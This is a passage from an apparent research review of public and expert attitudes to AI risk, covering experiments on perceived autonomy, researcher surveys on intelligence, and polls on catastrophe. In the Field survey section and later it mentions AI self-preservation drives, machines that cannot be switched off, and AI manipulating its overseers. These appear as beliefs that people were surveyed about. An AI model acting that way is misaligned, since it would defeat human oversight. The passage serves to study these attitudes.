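| 3 | 741 | autonomy | rose (partial eta-squared = 0.01) | no clear change |
| 3 | 741 | feeling | no clear change | fell (partial eta-squared = 0.01) |
| 4 | 1,451 | autonomy | rose (partial eta-squared = 0.003) | no clear change |
| 4 | 1,451 | feeling | no clear change | no clear change |

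Autonomy was the more reliable source of threat, raising perceived harm in all three experiments that varied it. But the effect was small. In Experiment 1 it was about half a point on the 7-point scale. In Experiment 4, the largest experiment, autonomy accounted for only 0.3% of the variation and barely reached statistical significance.

Reading that Corion had feelings made AI seem more harmful in Experiment 2 but not in Experiments 3 and 4. In Experiment 2, participants read nothing about Corion's autonomy, and those who read that it had feelings rated its autonomy about 37 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those who read that it had none. They seem to have assumed that a machine with feelings also makes its own decisions. In Experiments 3 and 4, everyone also read whether Corion was autonomous. Pauketat and colleagues favour the explanation that feelings raised perceived harm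 in Experiment 2 by making Corion seem autonomous, though they note that ChatGPT's arrival between the experiments may also have changed people's reactions.

Across all the measures, feeling had a larger average effect than autonomy (d = 0.90 versus 0.70). That average includes ratings of how much of a mind Corion had, so it doesn't mean that people found feeling more frightening. According to *Mind reading machines*, people in earlier studies often found machines with emotions and desires eerier than machines with thoughts and plans, and accepted them less. But people can find a machine eerie without expecting it to escape human control.

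#### Why autonomy didn't increase support for bans

People who thought AI more harmful also tended to support bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. We might therefore expect autonomy to have raised support for bans at least a little. If it did so only by making AI seem more harmful, we can estimate the effect in Experiment 1 by multiplying its effect on harm by the correlation, which was 0.51 in that experiment:

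0.28 × 0.51 ≈ 0.14

The observed effect of 0.12 is close to this but far too small for an experiment with 254 people to detect reliably, so Experiment 1 doesn't show that fear of autonomy has no influence on policy views. But autonomy had even less effect on support for bans in the larger experiments. The proposed bans weren't an obvious remedy for an assistant that turns itself on, so a question about switching off autonomous systems might have got a different answer.

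The description of Corion may have kept the effect on perceived harm small as well. Its only act of independence was to read about the weather. Participants would probably have been more alarmed if it had given up its maths to read about its own off switch. Every participant also read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and told it to work overtime, which may have made them feel sorry for it.

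In some of Myers and Everett's experiments, superhuman intelligence raised danger ratings by about a point, a larger effect than Pauketat and colleagues found for autonomy. This doesn't show that people fear intelligence more than autonomy. Myers and Everett asked about the machine they had described, whereas Pauketat and colleagues asked about AI in general, and one imaginary assistant gives people little reason to change their minds about all AI.

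### Is autonomy part of intelligence?

The Corion experiments would be evidence that people's conception of intelligence affects their fear if people considered autonomy part of intelligence, but most of the evidence suggests that they don't. Before the main experiments, Pauketat and colleagues had 100 people rank the capacities they associated with autonomy and with sentience. For autonomy, people chose independence, self-control, free will and the ability to change one's goals. They associated "human-like intelligence" with sentience, along with emotions and self-awareness. This is only indirect evidence, because the researchers didn't ask them what intelligence consists of.

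In Sternberg's surveys, folk conceptions of intelligence included being motivated by goals and seizing opportunities. Neither requires autonomy, in the sense of choosing one's own goals, though both sound a little like it. An obedient employee can do both in pursuit of someone else's goals. The goal-achievement definition of intelligence doesn't require autonomy either. By that definition, a system that achieves whatever goals its owner gives it could be as intelligent as one that chooses its own.

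The case for AI risk requires a machine to act without waiting for permission at every step, but not to choose its own goals, since it could do enormous harm pursuing a goal its designers gave it by mistake. People who fear autonomy are therefore worried about something that matters to the argument, though it is distinct from intelligence.

This complicates any attempt to link the three pictures of intelligence to fear of AI. A pocket calculator lacks social skill and does nothing until somebody presses a button, while a politician has social skill and pursues an agenda. If people who picture a calculator turned out to worry less, the reason might be the machine's passivity rather than their view of intelligence. Researchers would have to ask about ability and autonomy separately, as the Corion experiments did.

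### Does a capable machine need feelings?

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people do find a machine that feels more dangerous when asked directly. In May 2024 the researchers surveyed 582 people who had published at leading AI conferences and 825 American adults chosen to represent the country. They defined "subjective experience" as perceiving and feeling things from one's own point of view, as in seeing, hearing, or feeling pleasure or pain.

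Among the public, 59% agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, and 14% disagreed. Among AI researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. Neither group had a consensus on whether such systems would treat humanity more morally.

These answers seem to conflict with Experiments 3 and 4, in which Corion's feelings didn't make AI seem more harmful. Survey respondents may have assumed that an AI with feelings would also be autonomous. The survey's definition mentioned only perceiving and feeling, but participants in Experiment 2 inferred autonomy from much the same information. A question about AI with experiences is also likely to remind people of film robots that become sentient and rebel, and those robots are autonomous too.

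Some of Dreksler and colleagues' questions came close to the subject of intelligence by asking whether AI could do various tasks as well as a person without having subjective experience. Most of the public thought that AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no task for which most researchers thought so. These questions measured what people think ability requires, not what they think intelligence is. A person could believe that intelligence is pure reasoning and still think that a good judge has to know what suffering feels like.

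The answers nevertheless suggest how ideas about minds could affect judgments of AI. Suppose somebody believes that only a being with feelings can be a good therapist, and then hears that a chatbot is a good therapist. They might conclude that the chatbot has feelings and, like most of the public, may then consider it more dangerous. Or they might deny that it is doing real therapy and be no more worried than before. The percentages for the separate questions can't show how many people would react in each way.

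The two groups gave fairly similar forecasts of when machines might have experiences. The median researcher gave a 1% chance that AI systems already had them and a 70% chance that they would by 2100, while the median member of the public gave 5% and 60%. The groups disagreed more about what to do, with 41% of the public and 17% of researchers agreeing that developers should never choose to build such systems. The researchers were therefore less worried about subjective experience in AI, even though they thought it at least as likely by 2100.

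### How easily impressions of a machine's mind change

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* shows that people's impressions of a machine's mind can change in under five minutes. In November 2024, 470 American adults without special knowledge of AI either watched no video or watched one that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The machine video explained how a model predicts the next word, the tool video recommended everyday uses, and the companion video suggested that a model could connect with people socially.

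All participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far language models possess 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired. People who had watched the companion video rated cognitive capacities 5.00 on average, while everyone else rated them 4.47. The averages for emotional capacities were 2.15 and 1.62. Almost nobody thought the models had bodily feelings. The overall difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers had drawn further conclusions themselves.

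The companion video raised ratings of the models' mental capacities, but people who had watched it trusted the models' answers less (4.31) than people who had watched the tool video (4.77). In a follow-up with 604 people in August 2025, the companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities. Which video people watched made little difference to how often they accepted a chatbot's answers to factual questions, except that those who had watched the machine video were less likely to accept self-contradictory answers.

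The researchers measured trust and reliance, not fear, so the videos may have had no effect on how dangerous people thought AI was. But the experiment does make surveys on the subject harder to interpret. If a short video can change how people picture AI, some differences between respondents may just reflect what they recently watched or read.

### Fixed ability and the fear of being overtaken

Malleability theories, or beliefs about whether intelligence is fixed or can grow, could also affect how people feel about a machine that outperforms them.

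The proposed mechanism is that people who believe intelligence is fixed, like an adult's height, see a machine that surpasses them as permanently lowering their rank. Those who believe intelligence can grow would have less reason to treat losing to a machine as a measure of their worth, and may even learn something from it.

Research on human groups supports part of this. Simao and Brauer (2015) found that people who think groups can't change tend to feel threatened by meeting outsiders, because the meeting might expose their own group's shortcomings. This sense of threat affected how prejudiced they were. The pattern appeared both when the researchers measured people's beliefs and when they changed them experimentally.

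Dang and Liu (2022) extended the idea to AI robots in *Implicit theories of the human mind predict competitive and cooperative responses*. People's beliefs about whether the human mind can change predicted whether they responded to the robots as rivals or as partners. A companion paper from the same year, *A growth mindset about human minds promotes positive responses to intelligent technology*, found that people who think minds can grow respond more favourably to intelligent technology.

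The size of the relationship is clearer in a study of 247 Americans by Allan, Vonasch and Bartneck, in *The Doors of Social Robot Perception*. Participants read a description of robots that help around the home, and then completed a questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots. The more they believed that people can change, the less anxious they were about robots (r = −0.256). This belief went along with less than 7% of the variation in anxiety, or even less once the researchers took into account education, gender, experience with robots, exposure to science fiction and comfort with technology. With those controls, each point on the 6-point belief scale went with 0.08 points less anxiety on a 5-point scale. The scale is five points long from end to end, so the most extreme believers on each side would differ by:

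5 × 0.08 = 0.4 points

Comfort with technology had a far stronger association with anxiety, which differed by 0.57 points for each point on the comfort scale. Beliefs about change had no significant association with how willing people were to accept or use a robot.

The questions weren't really about intelligence either. One statement, that everyone is "a certain kind of person" and can do little to change that, is about character. Allan and colleagues predicted the result from the idea that people who see traits as fixed avoid risks and prefer things to stay as they are, rather than from rank. That explanation isn't obviously right, since O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that risk-averse Americans were, if anything, more supportive of AI.

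Another of their results does suggest that rank matters. People who saw traits as fixed liked the robot more if they thought of it as a servant (an average rating of 5.74 out of 7, against 4.96). For people who believed traits can change, this made almost no difference (5.80 against 5.69). A servant stays below its master, so it doesn't threaten anyone's position. But Allan and colleagues had tried to assign the roles of servant and assistant at random, and the descriptions didn't work as intended, so they had to compare people by how servant-like they happened to find the robot. Something else about those people could explain the difference.

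Allan (2022), in *Mind(sets) over machine*, tested a case much closer to machines overtaking people. Participants imagined losing a general knowledge quiz to a robot that beats human players. Those who saw traits as fixed rated such robots as a greater threat to human identity and to practical interests. Those who believed traits can change were more interested in playing against the robot. A robot that wins quizzes fits the view of intelligence as knowledge, so it can seem threatening to someone who minds losing to it, even if it has no social cunning.

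But feeling outranked doesn't always make people hostile. In a dissertation at the University of Würzburg, Grundke studied people who worked with a machine that did the job better than humans. She used a robot in a laboratory experiment with 104 people and a simulated AI in an online experiment with 589. The machine threatened people's sense of status, but those who felt more threatened were more willing to interact with it positively, the opposite of what she had expected.

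No known study has used current chatbots to repeat Allan's quiz experiment or Dang and Liu's work. The closest is *Mindsets and mirrors*, which included intelligent personal assistants and found that people with a growth mindset felt less threatened by AI. A repeat would be worthwhile because most people now have a machine on their phone that could beat them at general knowledge, which participants in 2022 had to imagine.

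Even a successful replication would be weak evidence about fear of catastrophe, because a person can hate being less intelligent than a machine without expecting it to kill anyone. A growth mindset may help someone who has lost a quiz, since they can study for the next one, but nobody can study hard enough to catch up with a machine far more intelligent than any human. So if people with a growth mindset are calmer about superintelligence, it is probably not because they have thought of a better answer to the argument that it is dangerous.

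### The "AI effect"

When AI overtakes people, they can also respond by changing their minds about what matters. The psychologists Santoro and Monin found that after reading about advances in AI, people rated distinctively human traits as more essential to being human. They call this the "AI effect". Pauketat and colleagues describe it as an effort to distinguish people from advanced AI systems that share human attributes.

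Computer scientists have long used the same name for a related habit. Once a program can do something that used to seem intelligent, people say the task never needed real intelligence. For example, someone in 1990 might have thought that only an intelligent being could play chess like a grandmaster. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, they might have decided that chess was mere calculation and that real intelligence was the ability to hold a conversation. Now that chatbots can hold one, they might say real intelligence is empathy.

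Someone who narrows their definition of intelligence every time machines improve will never see an intelligent machine, because they have come to use the word for whatever machines can't do yet. If they also hear "ability" as "intelligence", the first step in the case for AI risk, that AI systems come to surpass people in ability, will always sound false to them. But their reaction is not evidence of what the machines can do. Patel complained that people who worry about AI risk can define intelligence so broadly that it is powerful by definition. Narrowing the definition whenever machines improve is no better as an argument, because it makes machines harmless by definition.

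Changing one's mind about chess could still be reasonable, because great skill at chess usually comes with other abilities in people, and Deep Blue showed that a machine can have the skill without the rest. We could tell an honest correction from an excuse by asking the person to say in advance which achievement would convince them, and then seeing whether they stick to it.

Santoro and Monin's result also does not show that people redefine intelligence, because a trait can be essential to being human without being part of intelligence. Someone who reads about a machine that proves theorems may decide that love is what makes us human and still accept that the machine is more intelligent than they are.

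The video experiments provide slight evidence that people's standards change. Between November 2024 and August 2025, the average rating of language models' cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 to 5.22, although the models had improved. Ratings of their emotional capacities hardly changed. Cheng and colleagues' metaphors showed a similar fall in perceived competence. But people may have used chatbots more and seen more of their mistakes, and the researchers suggest that growing familiarity could explain the fall. They also screened the two samples slightly differently.

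In the Rethink Priorities poll, most Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people. This is evidence against the view that most people reserve the word "intelligent" for whatever machines can't do, since people who used the word that way should have rejected the idea. But they may change the standard only after a machine has met it, and a forecast wouldn't reveal that.

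The AI effect may not make people less afraid, either. Pauketat and colleagues cite research suggesting that people feel more threatened when something non-human shares capacities they consider uniquely human, such as wisdom, than when it shares capacities that animals also have, such as feeling pain. Someone who has decided that empathy is what makes us human may be untroubled by a machine that proves theorems but shaken by one that comforts a dying friend better than they can.

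## Surveys of what AI researchers mean by intelligence and how they judge the risk

Many AI researchers agree on what intelligence involves but disagree about whether AI has it. Their judgments of risk seem to correlate with whether they think of AI as a tool or as an agent with drives of its own, rather than with their views on intelligence.

The evidence comes mainly from two surveys. One covered what researchers mean by "intelligence" and the other covered how dangerous they think AI is, but neither covered both.

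### What researchers count as intelligence

Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, surveyed 303 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025. They recruited through academic mailing lists and social media, and most respondents worked at universities, mainly in Europe and North America. The respondents' fields included machine learning, language processing, linguistics and neuroscience.

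Respondents ticked every criterion that was relevant to their own use of the word "intelligence". They then ticked every criterion that they thought was lacking in systems based on large language models, such as ChatGPT:

| Criterion | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in current systems |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Knowledge acquisition | 79% | 44% |
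| Problem solving | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | 63% | 47% |
| Goal achievement | 55% | 32% |
| Interaction with an environment | 45% | 43% |
| Embodiment | 23% | 53% |

Generalization meant handling new types of data and situations, and adaptability meant making sense of new environments or tasks. The two are nearly the same, and people who ticked one tended to tick the other (correlation of 0.45). Reasoning meant logical inference.

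Reasoning fits the calculation picture and knowledge acquisition fits the knowledge picture, so most researchers accept part of both. But they could select as many criteria as they liked, so the percentages don't show which one comes to mind first. Researchers who include both logic and learning would have given the same answers whichever they consider more central to intelligence.

None of the ten criteria was social. The questionnaire also included creativity, consciousness and language understanding, but these aren't social skills either, and Højer and colleagues left them out of their main analysis because the terms were too vague. The survey therefore can't show whether researchers consider social ability part of intelligence. The Hong Kong survey built from test items had much the same limitation.

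A few researchers brought up social skill themselves. Thirty-five people filled in an optional box for missing criteria, and social and emotional traits were prominent among their suggestions. In another comment, one respondent wrote that "awareness, empathy and altruism are key elements in (my interpretation of) intelligence" and seriously doubted that a machine would combine all three soon. Sternberg's shoppers and commuters also described social intelligence as decency rather than cunning. Most people skip optional boxes, so these answers don't show that only about a tenth of researchers value social skill.

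The 55% figure for goal achievement may also understate support for Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. Højer and colleagues described goal achievement as accomplishing defined objectives and optimising for specific tasks, which a thermostat does in a small way. Legg and Hutter's definition is broader and closer to two other options, generalization and adaptability, so researchers who chose those two but not goal achievement may still accept most of it. Those options resemble the definition partly because Højer and colleagues drew up their list from 72 definitions that Legg and Hutter had helped to collect.

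The professors Sternberg surveyed in 1985 had ideas of intelligence that seemed to reflect their own work. Højer and colleagues found no significant differences between fields, so neuroscientists and linguists presumably valued generalization about as much as AI researchers did, even though the idea seems to reflect AI researchers' own work. In machine learning, generalization is the technical term for doing well on data that a system hasn't seen in training. Some of the groups were very small, however, and a checklist makes answers look more alike than free descriptions would.

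Another 86 people began the survey but didn't finish it. Many left after the background questions, just before being asked what intelligence is. Højer and colleagues suspect that even researchers interested in the subject find this hard to specify, though some may have left because they were busy.

### The same criteria, different verdicts

Only 29% of the researchers agreed that current systems were intelligent, and about 40% thought that future systems based on similar technology would be. When asked about a list of living things and machines, fewer researchers called chatbots intelligent than ants, but more called chatbots intelligent than amoebas.

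About 56% of students called current systems intelligent, compared with 48% of postdoctoral researchers and 23% of senior researchers. Yet the criteria they selected for intelligence hardly differed by career stage. Students were less likely to require interaction with an environment, which chatbots arguably lack, and this might explain a little of the gap. Most of it must have another cause, such as how often people use the systems or how strictly they apply a criterion.

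It is hard to predict a person's view of AI from their conception of intelligence. Two researchers can agree that intelligence requires reasoning but disagree about whether a particular chatbot reasons. Agreement on the criteria therefore doesn't settle whether AI is intelligent, and it is even less likely to settle whether AI is dangerous.

Only 16.2% of respondents said that they wanted to create technology that met their own notion of intelligence. These respondents were more likely than others to call current systems intelligent, although the relationship was fairly weak (0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1). Their criteria for intelligence were no different from anyone else's. Wanting to build an intelligent machine may incline people to see intelligence in existing machines, or seeing it there may make them more likely to think the goal worth pursuing. Researchers who study how technology and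 society affect each other were more likely to disagree strongly that current systems were intelligent.

Some of the 71% who rejected the word "intelligent" may still have been worried about AI. A researcher can think that a system has no real intelligence and still fear that it will help somebody make a biological weapon. It's also possible to think a system is intelligent and not fear it, since the researchers who want to build intelligent machines presumably don't all expect them to be a disaster.

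The answers are also nearly two years old. The 59% who thought that reasoning was lacking said so before AI settled the invariant subspace problem. A repeat of the survey would probably find fewer researchers who say that AI can't reason. It's less clear that many more would call it intelligent, since the "AI effect" could lead them to decide that proofs were never the important part of intelligence.

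### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey that asked about danger directly. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 took part. A response rate of about 10% is common in surveys of AI experts, but it means people with strong feelings about AI risk could easily be over-represented.

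The respondents rated nine statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Several concern AGI, or artificial general intelligence. To write the statements, Field used a language model to extract common objections from 42 interviews with AI experts and then reworded the main ones:

| Statement (shortened) | All who agree | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
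|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
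| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field sees two worldviews in the answers, one in which AI is a controllable tool and another in which it is an uncontrollable agent. People who agreed that future AIs will have no goals of their own also tended to agree that we can always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. This first view is close to the position Narayanan and Kapoor defend. People who believed that AIs will have self-preservation drives tended to think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

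The two views were also associated with different preferences about whether and when to build AGI. Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, while those who wanted it never to be built rated it 1.8.

#### Two camps or one scale

Field found these groups by correlating the answers to each pair of statements, then drawing a network that linked pairs with a correlation of at least 0.25. The network groups statements rather than people, and Field describes no procedure for sorting respondents into two camps. Such a network could look the same even if the respondents did not form camps.

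The experts in Field's survey may be spread along a single scale from unconcerned to very concerned, with the statements forming two groups because some express reassurance and others express worry. A survey about dogs could produce the same pattern. Answers about whether dogs are loyal and good company would go together, as would answers about whether they bite and smell, even if most people liked dogs moderately and only a few were at either extreme.

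If researchers fall into two camps with different ideas of what AI is, someone could try to change those ideas. But if they differ only in how concerned they are, saying that AI is a tool may just be another way of saying they aren't worried. Field could test which is true by looking for a gap in the middle of the scale of concern, or by grouping people by their whole pattern of answers.

Some of the link between the tool view and low concern is also true by definition, since Field counts the statement that risks are overstated as part of the tool view. The other two beliefs in that view, about goals and off switches, correlate with that statement, and this is the informative part of the link. A correlation of 0.25, the minimum for a link in the network, accounts for only about 6% of the variation, so plenty of experts must think of AI as a tool and worry anyway, perhaps because they fear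 what people will do with it.

#### Is this a conception of intelligence?

Field concludes that some disagreements about safety come from different ideas of what artificial intelligence is. No other survey of researchers comes closer to the claim that conceptions of intelligence shape judgments of risk. But Field's statements are about goals and control, which are closer to the autonomy that Pauketat and colleagues varied in the Corion experiments. A person with any of the three pictures of intelligence could hold either view. One of Field's respondents wrote that "intelligence and autonomy are orthogonal", and that language models understand a lot but have no motives of their own.

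Field also defined AGI for all respondents as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, possibly with other advanced abilities. Giving everyone the same definition was sensible because answers about AGI vary with the definition, but it replaced the respondents' own ideas with something like a superhuman physicist. Patel's argument that physicists don't run the world would apply to such a machine, and an expert who agreed with Patel could have rated the danger low for that reason without the survey showing it.

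The figures most likely to be out of date after AI's recent results in mathematics are the 42% of respondents who thought AGI, defined this way, was too far away to worry about and the 27% who thought existing methods could produce it.

### Does knowing the arguments make researchers worry?

Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research on AI safety, rather than because they have considered and rejected its premises. If so, people who worry about AI could overcome this scepticism by explaining themselves better.

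Field asked respondents how well they knew four terms from AI safety, including "instrumental convergence" and "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors). The answers ranged from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

According to the paper's abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results 21% is the share who knew the term well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and the remaining 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. So at least 37% had heard of the term, and the true figure is higher unless nobody chose "heard of it". Many experts were unfamiliar with the term, but the abstract overstates how many.

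The experts' unfamiliarity with technical concepts also extends beyond safety. About 43% had little or no familiarity with empirical risk minimization, a basic idea in the theory of machine learning. AI researchers specialise, and many don't know the terms used in other subfields.

People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, but 51% agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge in advanced AIs. Many of those who agreed had evidently met the idea elsewhere or thought of it themselves.

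#### Seven safety researchers

Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. This knowledge accounts for only about 5% of the variation in their views, and a handful of safety researchers may be responsible for most of the correlation.

The paper gives the share of safety researchers as 9.3%, which would be about ten of the 111 respondents. But the occupation percentages fit a total of 86 people, eight of them in safety. The averages for safety researchers in the table above are all multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from seven people. The safety researchers disagreed strongly that the risks are overstated (an average of 1.57, against about 3.3 for the others), and they knew the safety terms much better.

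A correlation across a whole sample combines differences between groups with differences inside them. To estimate the part that comes from the gap between the seven and everyone else, we multiply the two groups' shares of the sample by the gaps in familiarity and agreement, then divide by the two standard deviations. Suppose that the safety researchers average 3.5 on Field's familiarity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, and the others 1.1, with a standard deviation of 1.3. Then:

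(0.08 × 0.92 × 2.4 × −1.7) / (1.3 × 1.2) ≈ −0.19

The familiarity figures are guesses that fit the published percentages. If they are roughly right, most of the correlation of −0.23 comes from seven people, and familiarity with instrumental convergence was barely related to concern among the other experts.

The result for scalable oversight holds up somewhat better. Among experts who knew the term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. The first group had about 26 people, of whom about four agreed. The seven safety researchers' average was too low for any of them to have agreed. If all seven were in this group, removing them leaves about four of 19 who agreed, or 21%. That is still well below 41%, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance.

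Leaving out the safety researchers isn't entirely fair to Field, though. They know the arguments best, and if learning the arguments worried them and led them into safety work, they are exactly the people who should count. But a single survey can't show whether the knowledge or the worry came first. Most of the safety researchers came from an AI safety fellowship, and people who are already worried about AI are more likely to apply for one. Once there, they will learn the vocabulary whether or not it changes their minds. Likewise, a researcher who finds the subject silly has little reason to read about it.

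People who can define "transubstantiation" are probably more likely than average to be Catholic, but that doesn't mean explaining the word to atheists would convert them.

#### A randomised reading

Field's survey also included an experiment, which avoids the question of which came first. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned texts and then rated the statements again. In one text, the computer scientist Stuart Russell discussed the problem of giving AI the right goals. In another, Bill Joy warned about the dangers of technology more generally. The third, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, vividly described how AI might develop in the near future. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

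Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. If unfamiliarity were the main reason for scepticism, we might expect a good explanation by Russell to make a visible difference.

But this was a weak test. The reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people continued to the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text. A simple comparison of two groups that size reliably detects only a large effect, with a Cohen's d of about 0.85. Field's before-and-after ratings would help a little, but the experiment could still have missed a moderate effect. Years of reading might also influence people in ways a five-minute text can't. Kestin and Soares found that an hour with a worried expert changed some newcomers' views, though their audience had chosen to attend.

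The respondents' comments suggest that some of them understood the arguments but weren't persuaded. One objected that the text extrapolated naively from a graph. Another compared it to the claim that a chip with as many transistors as the brain has neurons would be as intelligent as a person. These disagreements are about evidence, so clearer definitions wouldn't resolve them.

### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

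Individual estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI vary enormously. Field contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who thinks it is effectively zero. In September 2026, a leading researcher at Anthropic said there was more than a 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). A colleague had just resigned over similar fears.

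Surveys are a better guide to what most AI researchers think than quotations, which often come from famous people with extreme views. The largest survey Field cites is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024). Field reports that roughly 40% of respondents put the probability of catastrophic outcomes from progress in AI above 10%.

This makes serious concern common among researchers, though not universal. It also helps explain an apparent contradiction in Field's results, where 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Since these add up to 120%, at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe can reasonably believe that Yampolskiy overstates the risk and that 5% is far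 too high to ignore.

Agreement that risks are "overstated" is a poor measure of how much risk somebody sees, because it depends on what they have heard other people say. An expert whose colleagues talk of near-certain doom may tick "overstated" and still be more worried than one whose colleagues never mention the subject.

Researchers have probably become more anxious since then. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Sandle takes this as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. But a researcher could want to slow down without expecting catastrophe, perhaps to give the job market time to adjust or governments time to write laws.

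These numbers don't show what the researchers think intelligence is. Two researchers could both put the risk at 10%, one because they picture a machine that manipulates the people overseeing it and the other because they picture one that designs a virus.

### Researchers and the public

In some surveys, AI experts are less worried than the public, as we would expect if knowing more about AI made people calmer. In an interview with Robert Wiblin in September 2025, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center described a "night and day" gap between an increasingly apprehensive American public and deeply optimistic AI experts. The public feared that AI would weaken basic human abilities and that nobody could really control it.

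The fear that AI is uncontrollable resembles Field's agent view, and it seems to be common among people who have never heard of instrumental convergence. So not knowing the safety literature can't be enough to make someone think of AI as a harmless tool. Pew's optimistic experts could also have given a 10% chance of catastrophe without contradicting themselves, because a person can expect AI to do a lot of good and still think it might go terribly wrong.

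Højer and colleagues point out that Pew's 2025 survey of the public and AI experts didn't ask how respondents defined AI. One group may have been thinking, for example, of a chatbot that does homework and the other of a program that discovers drugs.

#### The present and the future

In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues put mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 employees of the AI company Anthropic, where the researchers also work (*The AI expectations gap*, 2026). In one set of questions, respondents predicted when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone actually used it for that. The tasks ranged from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery.

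The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, as Park (2026) explains in a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*. They disagreed about the future:

| Expectation for 2030 | American public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can make a Nobel-level discovery | 39% | 91% |
| AI can do at least 80% of my current work | 5% | over half |
| Average share of my working time that AI could cover | 28% | 75% |

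The rows about work cover only American adults who have jobs. Sacher and colleagues also fed the answers into an economic model. Answers from the median member of the public implied economic growth of 5.4% in 2030, while the median employee's implied 17.1%.

The real gap may be slightly wider. Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and Park notes that the analysis leaves them out. If 21% gave that answer to the question about Nobel-level discoveries, the 39% would be only about 31% of everybody who was asked. Employees could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. Public expectations are also changing quickly, and the 39% had risen to 44% when the survey was repeated in September.

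The Anthropic employees surveyed came from every department, so they aren't a sample of AI researchers. They chose to work for a company that expects rapid progress, and they would benefit from it. But they also use the newest models all day, which gives them information most people lack. The survey can't show how much each of these factors affected their answers.

Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the strength of this link was very similar in the two groups. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups have different expectations about AI but reason similarly about its effects on the labour market.

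If judgments of catastrophic risk work in the same way, experts and the public would disagree mostly about how capable AI will become, and much less about what that capability leads to. But unemployment is much easier to imagine than catastrophe. Someone who pictures AI as a calculator can see how it might put a bookkeeper out of work, but may still think it absurd that a calculator could take over a government.

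Expecting less of AI doesn't seem to have made the public calm, either. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a September poll, taken after warnings from people in the industry, in which about two thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. In another poll that month, at most 44% of Americans expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. If both polls are accurate, at least a fifth of the public saw the risk without expecting AI to match the best scientists by then. They may expect it to do so later, or they may think a machine can be dangerous without being brilliant.
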